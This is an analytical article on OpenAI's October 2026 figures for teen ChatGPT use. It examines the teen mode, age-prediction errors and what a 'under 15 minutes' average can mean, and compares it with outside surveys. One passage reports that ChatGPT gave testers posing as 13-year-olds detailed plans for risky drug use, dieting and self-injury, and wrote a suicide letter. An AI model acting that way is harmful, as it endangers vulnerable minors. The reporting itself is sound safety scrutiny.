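# OpenAI's first report on how teens use ChatGPT

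## What OpenAI published in October 2026

Teenagers use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for schoolwork, questions about daily life and, in some cases, companionship. According to figures OpenAI published on 7 October 2026, teens use it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Reuters reported both figures that day in a story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

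The Reuters story has two further results:

- In nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared (a notice that suggests stopping for a while after long use), the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.
- Users with access to ChatGPT for Teens, the chatbot's mode for 13- to 17-year-olds, sent more education-related messages and used its learning tools.

Those tools include learning visualizations, meant to make difficult concepts easier to see, and Study Mode, which guides students with questions and hints instead of just giving the answer. Reuters does not say how many people use either.

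### A product announcement with figures in it

OpenAI published the figures in a post on its website, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, rather than in a research document. Reuters called it OpenAI's first report on teen use. OpenAI labeled the post "Product". It had labeled its July post on teenagers "Safety" and its August one both "Product" and "Safety".

The October post has four parts. The first, "What we're seeing so far", covers teen use, and OpenAI describes its contents as "early progress". The rest is news about products and partners: a college planner, support for Boston Children's Hospital in engaging teens, and new flashcards and quizzes. OpenAI also announces a teen AI council. Some news coverage focused on the planner. *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens to track applications* (Revell, 2026), published by Fox Business, describes it as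 a way for American high school students to track deadlines, financial aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers.

Reuters reported the results without the details needed to check them. The story does not give the number of teen accounts behind the average, the dates of the measurement period, a breakdown by country or age, or the rule for when a session starts and stops. It also mentions no dataset that outsiders could examine. A breakdown by country would be useful because OpenAI puts ChatGPT's total at 1.2 billion users and stresses how many countries and backgrounds they come from. Reuters also does not say by how much education-related messages rose, or which group OpenAI compared these users with.

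OpenAI had published a figure on what teenagers do with ChatGPT before October. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published on 16 July, says that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it in a single week for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity". The October figures' main addition to the public record is data on minutes of use and session length, which the July post does not include.

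### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of its ordinary chatbot, on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the mode switches on automatically for anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that adults whom the software misclassifies can verify their age to switch out of it. The mode was about seven weeks old when OpenAI published its figures, and some teens may have had it for less time.

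Much of the design concerns homework. In Study Mode, ChatGPT responds to a problem with guiding questions, hints and checks of understanding. In OpenAI's algebra example, ChatGPT first asks how the student would like to approach the exercise, then goes through the solution one step at a time. Teens can turn on Study Mode whenever they like. If a teen seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, a "responsible homework reminder" may suggest Study Mode. Families can also set Study Hours, a daily or weekly window in which Study Mode is on by default. Outside those hours, teens can still get ordinary answers unless a parent intervenes, so a count of Study Mode users would cover only part of the schoolwork done with ChatGPT.

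OpenAI applies stricter limits for teens on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. Its rules for under-18s also bar ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or suggesting that it has feelings or consciousness. Teens see break reminders during extended use and occasional notices that they are talking to an AI. Before they upload a picture that might be private or sensitive, ChatGPT warns them against sharing it.

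Parents who link their accounts to their teen's can set Quiet Hours, when the teen cannot use ChatGPT. They can also turn off voice mode, manage access to image generation, and make Study Mode the default for every new chat. eWeek noted that linking does not give parents access to the teen's conversations. Instead, OpenAI sends parents an alert when its systems flag a high-risk conversation. It limits how much of the conversation an alert reveals, reasoning that teens are entitled to some privacy and that the alert is meant to prompt help offline.

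The content limits and break reminders apply even if a teen's account isn't linked to a parent's, but OpenAI can send parental notifications only if the two accounts are linked.

### From parental controls to a teen mode

OpenAI released these features in stages over about a year. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the company pledged in 2025 to strengthen its safeguards for younger users and people in crisis, and added parental controls that September. OpenAI also faces a prominent lawsuit from the family of a 16-year-old who killed himself after lengthy interactions with ChatGPT.

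Tests by outsiders had added to the pressure. In 2025 researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-injury. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports for the Associated Press that the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalized plans for it. When asked, it also wrote a suicide letter to the child's parents. A check that looked only for warnings would have missed the plans that followed them.

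In the year that followed, OpenAI rolled out age prediction, a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. It also revised the under-18 part of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for an international institute on AI safety for young people.

In July OpenAI made break reminders more frequent for teens who spend extended time in ChatGPT and let parents turn on Study Mode through parental controls. It also extended parental alerts, which had covered signs of potential self-harm, to cases in which it had deactivated a linked teen's account over violent threats or acts of violence. With the August launch, it added Study Hours, the homework reminders and parental alerts for eating disorders.

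Because the product was changing this quickly, the dates behind the October figures matter more than they would for a settled product. A break-reminder result from June would reflect a different reminder schedule than one from September. Dates also matter for Study Mode results, since parents could not require the mode in a teen's new chats before July.

### OpenAI's case for teen access

In July, OpenAI explained why it lets teenagers use ChatGPT. It argued that today's teens are the first generation to grow up with AI, and that the technology will shape much of their adult lives. It also said that most teens on ChatGPT already use it for learning or other practical purposes. In OpenAI's view, keeping them away until adulthood would be like barring an earlier generation from the internet or search engines until age 18, and would leave them less prepared. OpenAI added that access must come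 with protections designed for teenagers.

OpenAI had made a version of this argument in June with a different comparison. It wrote that mass literacy in the twentieth century required both printed text and trained teachers, and that safe AI could now open up personal tuition in a similar way. In the same post, it accepted that responsibility for safety should not fall primarily on parents or young people. In its August launch post, OpenAI also argued from fairness, quoting Racquel Gibson, a high school math teacher in Miami, who said that some students have nobody at home who can help when they get stuck.

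Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, gave Axios a more defensive reason. Jonas said that teens are using AI anyway and that, without a protected option from OpenAI, they would turn to "a less safe model experience". This argument can hold even if ChatGPT isn't good for teenagers, but it requires that ChatGPT be better than whatever they would use instead and that a good number of them would switch if OpenAI shut them out. Both claims are testable, but Jonas offered no evidence for either in the interview.

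The comparison with search engines is fair for homework but weaker for companionship, the use that worries critics most, because search engines never led to emotional overreliance on a similar scale. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies and advocates for sensible use of digital media, said in 2025 that social AI companions are unsafe for children because their design creates emotional attachment and dependency. His warning was about a narrower category than ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a general-purpose tool. But a general chatbot can also serve as a companion, and Ortutay cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of American teens had turned to AI chatbots for companionship. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called emotional overreliance on the technology a "really common thing" among young people.

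OpenAI responds to its critics with the design of its teen mode, which bars ChatGPT from using romantic language or pretending to have feelings. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the aim is to treat "teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor exposing them to material they should not see. OpenAI and its critics agree that unprotected access would be a mistake, but they disagree about whether such protections work in practice and whether teenagers' use is mostly brief and practical. OpenAI offers the October figures as evidence that it is.

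### Why the figures came out in October

OpenAI had promised at the end of its August launch post to "measure and publish what we are learning", but gave no date or list of measures. By then it had begun publishing test results on how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s, in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. These results appeared in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. The October figures add data on how teenagers themselves behave, which only OpenAI can observe across its whole service.

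OpenAI published the report amid growing concern about chatbots and adolescent mental health, heightened by the record of social media. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teens' use of both platforms to settle claims that it had designed them to addict children, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. The settlement raised obvious questions for other companies with large teenage audiences: how long young people stay, how many stay for hours, and whether they stop when prompted. OpenAI's figures address all three. Reuters interpreted the break-reminder result as an attempt to show that the company's steps to regulate teen use were working.

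OpenAI also held a panel in Washington that week, on 5 October, about responsible AI for teens, moderated by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. In Education Week's *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*, Langreo (2026) reported that the panelists suggested ways to give the industry an incentive to develop responsible products. They came from the American Psychological Association, the Center for Democracy & Technology, CodeAI and everyoneAI. OpenAI already worked with three of the four organizations. CodeAI had become a partner at the August launch, and in July OpenAI had listed the American Psychological Association and everyoneAI among the groups it works with.

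Common Sense Media was also on the July list. On 7 October, the day OpenAI published the figures, Common Sense Media's research arm published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The assessment rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, after tests with more than 4,000 prompts.

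## Which users are counted as teens

OpenAI doesn't know for certain how old most of its users are, so any figure about "teens", including the average of under 15 minutes a day, depends on which accounts it counts as belonging to teenagers. In its October post, OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Teens as the default for "accounts identified as under 18". The Reuters story in Geo News does not say whether the average covers exactly those accounts or a narrower set, such as accounts whose owners gave a teenage birth date.

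### How an account joins the teen group

OpenAI can place an account in the teen mode based on the age the account holder gave, a verified age, or age prediction, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens* help page. The mode is available only on personal plans, free or paid.

The simplest way to identify teens is by the age they state when they sign up, which relies on their honesty. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* assessment, testers opened accounts with stated ages between 13 and 19, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age.

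Age prediction is meant to catch people who gave a false age. According to a January 2026 OpenAI post about the rollout, the model uses how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time and the stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. The page does not give the weight of each signal or how confident the model must be before it moves an account.

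An age prediction can override the birth date a user gave. Someone who signed up as a 25-year-old may later find their account in the teen mode and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Predictions also change over time, so the same account could count as an adult's one month and a teen's the next.

Adults whom the model mistakes for teens can leave the teen mode by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that checks identity. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account. But verification is usually optional, so an adult who doesn't mind the extra limits can stay in the teen mode indefinitely, and OpenAI may keep counting them as a teen.

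Accounts also leave the group when their owners turn 18, and OpenAI can get this wrong too. If parents think a linked teen's account has lost its protections by mistake, OpenAI advises them on a help page to talk to the teen about verifying their age, which parents cannot do for them. A teen who prefers the adult version has less reason to get the error corrected than an adult wrongly placed in the teen version.

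### Who may be missing

Teens who registered as adults are the most obvious gap. Unless age prediction finds them, OpenAI counts their minutes as adult use.

Logged-out users are even harder to classify, because they have no stated age and no account history for a model to examine. When the teen mode launched in August, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders did not know how well OpenAI could detect logged-out teens or teens with false ages. They also pointed out that a stuck student might get the answer in a logged-out session. An average based on teen accounts would leave out that session.

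Some teenagers use an account that belongs to a parent or an older sibling. If the owner does most of the chatting, the account will look like an adult's, and the teen's time on it won't be counted as teen use. A teenager who has two accounts and spends 10 minutes a day on each would appear as two teens averaging 10 minutes instead of one averaging 20.

ChatGPT's terms do not allow children under 13 to use it, but many use chatbots anyway. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. Those figures cover all chatbots, but young people in the survey named ChatGPT by far the most often.

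An 11-year-old has to give a false age to open a ChatGPT account. A child who claims to be 14 is counted as a teen, while one who claims to be 20 is counted as an adult unless age prediction later moves the account to the teen mode. Children below the minimum age can therefore affect the average for teens, but they can't be identified as a separate group, because the model estimates only whether a user is under 18.

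### How often age prediction is wrong

OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate there. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, according to a March 2026 summary in The Decoder. Sherwood News also cited the Journal's 12% figure and, like The Decoder, was covering OpenAI's plan for an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic content, which made classing minors as adults especially serious.

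If the rate applied to all 100 million, about 12 million minors a week would be counted as adults. This is a rough estimate at best. The rate may cover only the model's predictions, in which case fewer teens would be miscounted overall, because those who gave their real age would already be in the teen group. The rate is also several months older than the October figures, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

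Neither summary gives a rate for the opposite error, classing adults as teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen mode during the global rollout, some of whom saw the steps for leaving it as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it planned to default users to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm their age.

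Even a low rate of this error could matter, because ChatGPT has far more adult users than teenage ones. Of its 1.2 billion users, 100 million are minors and about 1.1 billion are adults. Suppose, for illustration, that the model classed 1% of the adults as under 18. The teen group would then contain 11 million adults and the 88 million minors the model had correctly classified, so one in nine "teens" would be an adult.

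A stricter safety policy could make this worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends that OpenAI treat everyone it has not verified as an adult as underage. That would protect more teenagers who lie about their age, but it would also put many adults who never verified their age in the teen group. The group's average use would then be a poor measure of teenagers' use.

### The test with 19-year-olds' accounts

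The Youth AI Safety Institute tested age prediction as part of its wider assessment. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework, and needing their parents' permission or a lift. They also said that they were 13 and in middle school.

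None of the accounts moved to the teen mode, even though ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that it was talking to a minor and sometimes correctly gave the age as 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute warned that this could mislead parents, who might read a reply suited to a 13-year-old and assume that the teen protections were on.

In *ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI responded by saying it deliberately uses several signals to predict a user's age instead of simply accepting an age mentioned in a chat. The company said a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that during that time users get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

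A system that switched modes whenever someone typed "I'm 13" would misclassify many adults, because people write fiction, joke and ask questions on behalf of their children. But besides stating an age, the testers discussed teenage topics for a week and were active at times when students might be online, both of which OpenAI lists as signals. So the need for several signals explains only part of the result.

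The two-week limit is a better defense, because a seven-day test cannot show whether OpenAI would have moved the accounts in the second week. The test does show that a teenager can register as an adult, say repeatedly that they are 13, and still be outside the teen mode a week later. OpenAI's description of the process allows for that delay. Running the same accounts for three or four weeks would have been a much stronger test.

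OpenAI's claim about interim protections is harder to check. The testers saw no change in safeguards after they revealed their age, but they would also have seen none if OpenAI had applied the weaker protections from the start.

The test also doesn't provide an error rate. It used only a few accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area and run by people playing a role, whose habits may have differed from a real 13-year-old's in ways that the model detects. Still, the result is surprising if the model misses only 12% of minors. If the testers had used three accounts, each with an independent 12% chance of escaping detection, all three would have escaped less than 0.2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the 12% describes different conditions, perhaps accounts with a longer history or a truthful stated age.

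The delay matters for the usage figures as well as for safety. Until OpenAI identifies an account as a teenager's, the minutes spent on it may count as adult use. Reuters does not say whether OpenAI later reassigns them.

### What misclassification does to the average

Missing teens who registered as adults could skew OpenAI's averages. Suppose 100 teenagers use ChatGPT. OpenAI recognizes 80 of them as teens, and they average 12 minutes a day. The other 20 registered as adults and average 40 minutes. OpenAI would report a mean of 12 minutes for teens, but the true mean would be (80 × 12 + 20 × 40) ÷ 100, or 17.6 minutes.

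If the 20 missed teens were light users instead, averaging 5 minutes, the true mean would be 10.6 and the reported 12 would be too high. Adults counted as teens can also skew the reported mean. The table adds ten of them to the first case, once as heavy users and once as light users.

| Invented case | Reported mean (minutes) | True mean for teens (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 missed teens average 40 minutes | 12.0 | 17.6 |
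| 20 missed teens average 5 minutes | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| 20 missed teens average 40 minutes, and 10 adults averaging 60 count as teens | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 missed teens average 40 minutes, and 10 adults averaging 3 count as teens | 11.0 | 17.6 |

In the third case the two errors almost cancel out, so the reported figure happens to be nearly right, but in the fourth case they both skew it in the same direction.

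The same arithmetic puts some limits on how far the true mean could be from the reported one. This example assumes that the reported mean is 15 minutes a day and that OpenAI misses 12% of teens, and it ignores any adults in the teen group. If the missed teens averaged 40 minutes, the true mean would be 18 minutes. For the true mean to be 30 minutes, double the reported one, they would have to average 140 minutes. If OpenAI missed 30% of teens, an average of 65 minutes among them would be enough. A moderate miss rate is therefore unlikely to turn a low average into a very high one, unless the missed teens use ChatGPT far more than the rest.

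Teens the report doesn't count as teens might use ChatGPT more than those it does. Some probably register as adults because they want fewer restrictions, and those may be the keenest users. They also don't get the teen mode's break reminders, and their parents can't set Quiet Hours for them. But age prediction relies on users' activity, and a teenager who chats for an hour every day provides far more evidence than one who asks a question once a fortnight, so the missed group could contain many light users.

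Similarly, adults in the teen group who use ChatGPT heavily have the most to gain from verifying their age and leaving the group. Those who stay may be mostly occasional users, who would lower the group's average use.

OpenAI uses hours of activity and patterns of use to help decide who counts as a teen, and then measures how much time those users spend on ChatGPT. If the model has learned that teenagers typically use ChatGPT in short bursts around homework, it may be more likely to classify a teenager who uses ChatGPT for hours at night as an adult. OpenAI's description of the signals does not show whether this happens.

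The size and direction of the real error are unknown. Calculating them would require knowing the share of teens OpenAI misses, the share of the teen group who are really adults, and how many minutes a day each of these two groups uses ChatGPT. The 12% figure is at most a rough estimate of the share of teens missed.

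## What an average of under 15 minutes a day means

Even if OpenAI identified every teenager correctly, its average would still depend on which teens it counted. Suppose 100 teens have ChatGPT accounts and 40 of them use it on a given day for 35 minutes each, or 1,400 minutes in total. The average is 14 minutes over all 100 teens and 35 minutes over the 40 who used it that day. Both averages are correct, but a parent who wants to know how long teens typically spend on ChatGPT on a day they use it needs the second one.

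OpenAI also had to choose between a mean and a median, pick the weeks and countries to include, and decide what counts as time spent and when a session ends. The Reuters story in Geo News says only that teens spend under 15 minutes "a day on average", without explaining any of these choices. The figure is also only an upper limit. The true result is probably between 10 and 15 minutes, since OpenAI would have had good reason to say "under 10" if it were lower.

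### Days without ChatGPT

Reuters' wording suggests an average over all teen users, including those who did not open ChatGPT on a given day. The average then depends on how recently someone must have used ChatGPT to be counted. If OpenAI added another 100 teens who had signed up a year ago and never come back, the 14 minutes in the example would fall to 7, although nobody's habits had changed. Counting only teens who had used ChatGPT in the past week would give a higher average than counting every teen with an account.

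A rough calculation shows how far apart the two averages might be. EMARKETER's *Tomorrow's consumers are growing up on ChatGPT* cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, that the average user opens the ChatGPT app about 13 times a month. If each visit fell on a different day, the user would be active on 43% of days, and an average of 15 minutes over all days would mean about 35 minutes on each day of use. If some visits fell on the same day, there would be fewer days of use and more minutes on each. Sensor Tower's estimate covers users of all ages and only the app, so teenagers' use could be quite different.

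### Mean or median

"Average" usually refers to the mean, which is total time divided by the number of users. A few heavy users can raise the mean far above the median, which is the time spent by the user in the middle. If five teens use ChatGPT for 2, 4, 10, 20 and 114 minutes a day, the median is 10 minutes and the mean is 30.

Real data on young people's use of AI are even more lopsided. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the time that software recorded on the devices of 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17. Those who had used an AI app averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. At that rate, the median user spent about 25 minutes on AI apps over the around 141 days of data collected per child. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day.

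If OpenAI's figure is a mean and ChatGPT use is very uneven, most teens use it for far less than 15 minutes a day and a minority for far more. If it is a median, at least half of teens use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, but the mean, and therefore the total time teens spend on it, could be much higher.

### Which weeks and which countries

If OpenAI measured use over the seven weeks between the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and its October post, the average covers both the end of the summer holidays in many countries and the start of the school year. If teens averaged 8 minutes a day in the holidays and 18 in term, and the period was split evenly between the two, the overall average would be 13 minutes. OpenAI could then truthfully report "under 15" in October even though term-time use was above 15 minutes.

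Measuring use during the summer holidays could lower the median and raise the mean, since Maheux and colleagues found that pattern at weekends. Among 13- and 14-year-olds who used AI apps, the mean rose from 2.25 minutes on weekdays to 2.96 on weekend days, while the median fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The typical young teen used AI a little less at weekends, but some heavy users spent much longer on it when there was no school.

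Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that chatbot use varies considerably between countries. Learning and research were the main uses overall, but a growing share of young people, particularly in Brazil, also turned to chatbots for creative support, personal advice and social connection. A worldwide average could hide large differences between countries. If a quarter of teen users lived in countries that averaged 30 minutes a day and the rest lived in countries that averaged 8, OpenAI would report an average of 13.5 minutes.

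### What counts as a minute of use

A company could reasonably report time spent on ChatGPT as the time the chat is open, the time the user spends typing or reading, or the time spent typing alone. For example, a student with a chemistry problem might type a question for half a minute, read the answer for three minutes, and work on paper for ten with the chat still open. The student might then type a follow-up question for half a minute and read the reply for a minute. The three measures would give 15 minutes, five minutes and one minute.

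The rule for ending a session can also change the total. If OpenAI ended a session after five minutes without activity, the student's work would be split into two short sessions, and most of the time spent working on paper probably wouldn't be counted. With a 30-minute limit, the work would be one session of about 15 minutes. The rule also affects the measured share of teens who use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break.

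Voice conversations need a separate rule for measuring time. If a teen talked to ChatGPT for 20 minutes, a system that measured only typing would record no use. A system that measured how long voice mode stayed on would include pauses and time when the teen had stopped paying attention.

### What outside researchers have measured

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its records, so they either ask young people about their use or record it on their devices. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, surveyed teenagers online about how often they use chatbots. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* gives the survey's sample and dates, and The Star's *Survey* (2025) gives the detailed results. The Youth AI Safety Institute draws on the 2026 AI Census. *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), by the polling firm SSRS, explains that SSRS recruited children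 for the census through parents on its survey panel.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) published a different census, on how young people use screens in their free time. The same month, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported on a large student survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health nonprofit. All of these studies are American, and none measured minutes on ChatGPT alone.

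| Study | Sample and date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew survey, in The Star | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | How often they use AI chatbots | 64% ever; 28% daily, including 16% several times a day or almost constantly |
| AI Census, in Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Chatbot use and which ones they name | 67% have used one; 40% name ChatGPT |
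| Media census, in Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children aged 9–17, published October 2026 | AI use in free time, and time spent the day before | 77% of teens ever, 47% at least weekly; about an hour among those who used it the day before |
| JED Foundation survey, in NPR | 5,500 US students aged 9–17, reported October 2026 | Whether they have used an AI chatbot | 90% |
| Maheux and colleagues | 6,488 US children aged 4–17, September 2024–April 2025 | Recorded time in AI apps | Mean of 2.37 minutes a day and median of 0.18, among users |

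The share who have tried AI depends heavily on the question asked. In the AI Census, 67% had used a chatbot, but Common Sense Media (2026) announced the same survey by reporting that 86% use AI, a broader category. The later media census found that 65% had used AI in their free time. The JED Foundation's figure is the highest, at 90%, perhaps because it surveyed children in schools, where many use chatbots for classwork.

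The share of teens who use chatbots daily is more helpful for judging OpenAI's average than the share who have ever tried one. In Pew's survey, 28% of teens used chatbots daily and 64% had ever used one, so about 44% of those who had tried chatbots used them daily. That is close to the 40% in the opening example and suggests that the average across all teen users could easily be less than half the average across those active on a given day.

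### Do the outside data fit OpenAI's figure?

OpenAI's average isn't directly comparable with the figure from the October media census, in which teens who had used AI the day before said they spent about an hour with it. That hour is four times the 15-minute upper limit on OpenAI's average, but it covers every AI tool they used and excludes teens who didn't use AI that day.

If the 28% of American teens who use chatbots daily, according to Pew, spend an hour a day on them, the average is roughly 17 minutes across all teens, or 26 minutes across those who have ever used a chatbot. Counting teens who use chatbots less often would raise both averages. But OpenAI would see only the part of this time spent on ChatGPT. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who spoke to NPR, uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and has lately preferred Gemini.

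An average of under 15 minutes is therefore plausible if OpenAI averaged the time over all its teen users, but much harder to reconcile with the census if it included only those who opened ChatGPT that day. Use of other chatbots could explain part of the gap, and teenagers may overestimate their time in surveys, but together these would have to account for at least three-quarters of the reported hour.

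The metered data point in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 15-minute ceiling is more than six times the mean that Maheux and colleagues recorded among children who used AI apps, even though their figure covers all AI apps and not just ChatGPT. Including children who never used one would lower the mean to about 0.76 minutes a day.

Their method explains much of the difference. The data came from Aura, a commercial app that parents install to monitor a child's devices, and the time estimates are based on typing through a special keyboard. They leave out voice conversations, time spent only reading, and anything done in a web browser, which is how many students probably use ChatGPT on a laptop. If typing made up a fifth of active use, as in the chemistry example, 2.37 minutes of typing would correspond to about 12 minutes of typing and reading. The one-fifth ratio is invented, but it shows that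 the metered figure and OpenAI's could describe similar behavior.

The sample may also lower the estimate. Parents who pay for monitoring software probably supervise their children more closely than most, and the app can restrict what children do. Maheux and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for reasons like these. Five of the eight authors worked for Aura, which sells the software, but that seems unlikely to have lowered the recorded minutes.

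The data also end in April 2025, about a year and a half before OpenAI published its figures. Chatbots have become much more capable since the data were collected, and some teens who had barely tried them may now use them every day.

Survey answers suggest a somewhat higher average than OpenAI's, and device records suggest a much lower one, mostly because the methods count different things. This outside evidence doesn't confirm OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't suggest that the figure is wildly wrong either, provided it is an average over all teen users.

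### Next to TikTok and YouTube

Teenagers spend far more time watching videos. In *US Teen Digital Habits 2026*, a report for EMARKETER, Paola Flores-Marquez forecast that American teens would spend 1 hour and 18 minutes a day on TikTok in 2026, more than five times the 15 minutes that OpenAI gives as the upper bound for average ChatGPT use. Flores-Marquez also forecast that YouTube would reach 94.1% of teens, more than any other platform.

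Roughly a third of the teens in Pew's survey said they were on at least one of five social platforms "almost constantly", according to The Star. Half as many used chatbots several times a day or more. Common Sense Media found that a typical teen spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, with TV and video taking the largest share. Fifteen minutes would be about 3% of that, and some of those minutes would be spent on homework rather than entertainment.

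The gap was even wider on the devices that Aura monitored, where Maheux and colleagues recorded 1.5 minutes on AI apps for every 100 minutes on social apps. OpenAI's 15-minute ceiling and the TikTok forecast would give about 19 minutes of ChatGPT for every 100 of TikTok. The ratios differ partly because the Aura figure covers many social apps, while the forecast covers only TikTok.

Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or role-play, would be a more revealing comparison, but there is less data on them. In the Aura sample, 1,632 children had used ChatGPT, 172 had used the companion app PolyBuzz and 128 had used Character.AI. Seven of the 17 AI apps with at least ten users were companion apps. The paper doesn't report minutes for individual apps, so it doesn't show whether a typical Character.AI user stays longer than a typical ChatGPT user. A teen who spends five minutes a day on ChatGPT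 might spend two hours on a companion app, and OpenAI's average would include only the five minutes.

Even with perfect data, a minute on ChatGPT would not be equivalent to a minute on TikTok. A video feed always has another clip ready, and the company can show more ads the longer someone watches. Time is therefore a reasonable first measure of how strongly a feed holds a teenager's attention. Many chatbot conversations end when the student gets an answer.

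Shorter use of a chatbot can be worse than longer use. A student who asks ChatGPT to write an essay may need only three minutes, while one who uses Study Mode to plan and revise it may need an hour. If OpenAI's learning tools succeed in getting students to work through problems, average time could rise. A falling average might mean that teens depend less on ChatGPT, or that it now does their homework for them faster.

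The risk from personal conversations depends far more on what ChatGPT says than on how long they last. A chatbot responds to whatever a teenager has just told it, so a few minutes of bad advice about self-harm or dieting could do more damage than an hour of harmless videos.

### Brief use of a tool

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its figure shows teenagers using ChatGPT as a tool, asking a question, getting help and moving on, much as they would with a search engine. That fits its July figure on practical use. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) offers some independent support. It found that 57% of American teens have used chatbots to search for information and 54% for help with schoolwork, while 12% have got emotional support from them.

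Common Sense Media, one of OpenAI's main critics, has published evidence that also helps OpenAI's case. In the October census, only 11% of teens who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". When young people named the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teens and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. Supreet Mann, the organization's director of research, wrote for the Youth AI Safety Institute that children may be using AI as they would a search engine or word processor, which nobody expects them to love. Mann's other explanation was that teens feel ambivalent about using AI and so don't rate it highly.

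But teenagers don't use chatbots only as tools. In Pew's survey, 47% had used them for fun or entertainment. NPR reported that nearly two-thirds of the students in the JED Foundation's survey use chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they feel stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That is much higher than Pew's 12% for emotional support, probably because the JED question covers a wider range of feelings and uses. Sharda, for instance, uses chatbots to practice test questions, but also kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" before a chemistry test. Such exchanges might add only a few minutes to the daily average.

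The more serious objection is that an average reveals very little about any particular teenager. One teen might use ChatGPT for 14 minutes every afternoon to check algebra. Another might talk to it only once a week, for 98 minutes late on Sunday night, because they feel lonely. Both average 14 minutes a day. A parent would want to know only about the second, but neither would be counted among the teens who use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch.

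In the JED Foundation's survey, students who turned to AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and reported a greater history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use was contributing to these problems or whether students already in distress were more likely to seek it out. Maheux, who was not involved in the survey, said preliminary data from other researchers suggested that both might be happening.

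OpenAI's average doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because it combines distressed teenagers' conversations with other teens' homework use. It is still useful evidence that most teens don't spend hours a day on ChatGPT. To assess use by the teenagers parents and clinicians worry about most, OpenAI would need to report how use varies among teens, how long they spend on ChatGPT on the days they use it, and how much of that time goes to personal conversations.

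## Teens who use ChatGPT for more than three hours

OpenAI reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, the only figure it has published on how much use varies among them. The figure adds less than it seems to, because the average already limits how many teens could use ChatGPT that long. If teens average 15 minutes a day, at most one in 12, or about 8%, could use it for three hours on a given day, and only if the others didn't use it at all. The new figure lowers that limit to 2%, provided that it also describes a single day.

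### A day, a week or longer

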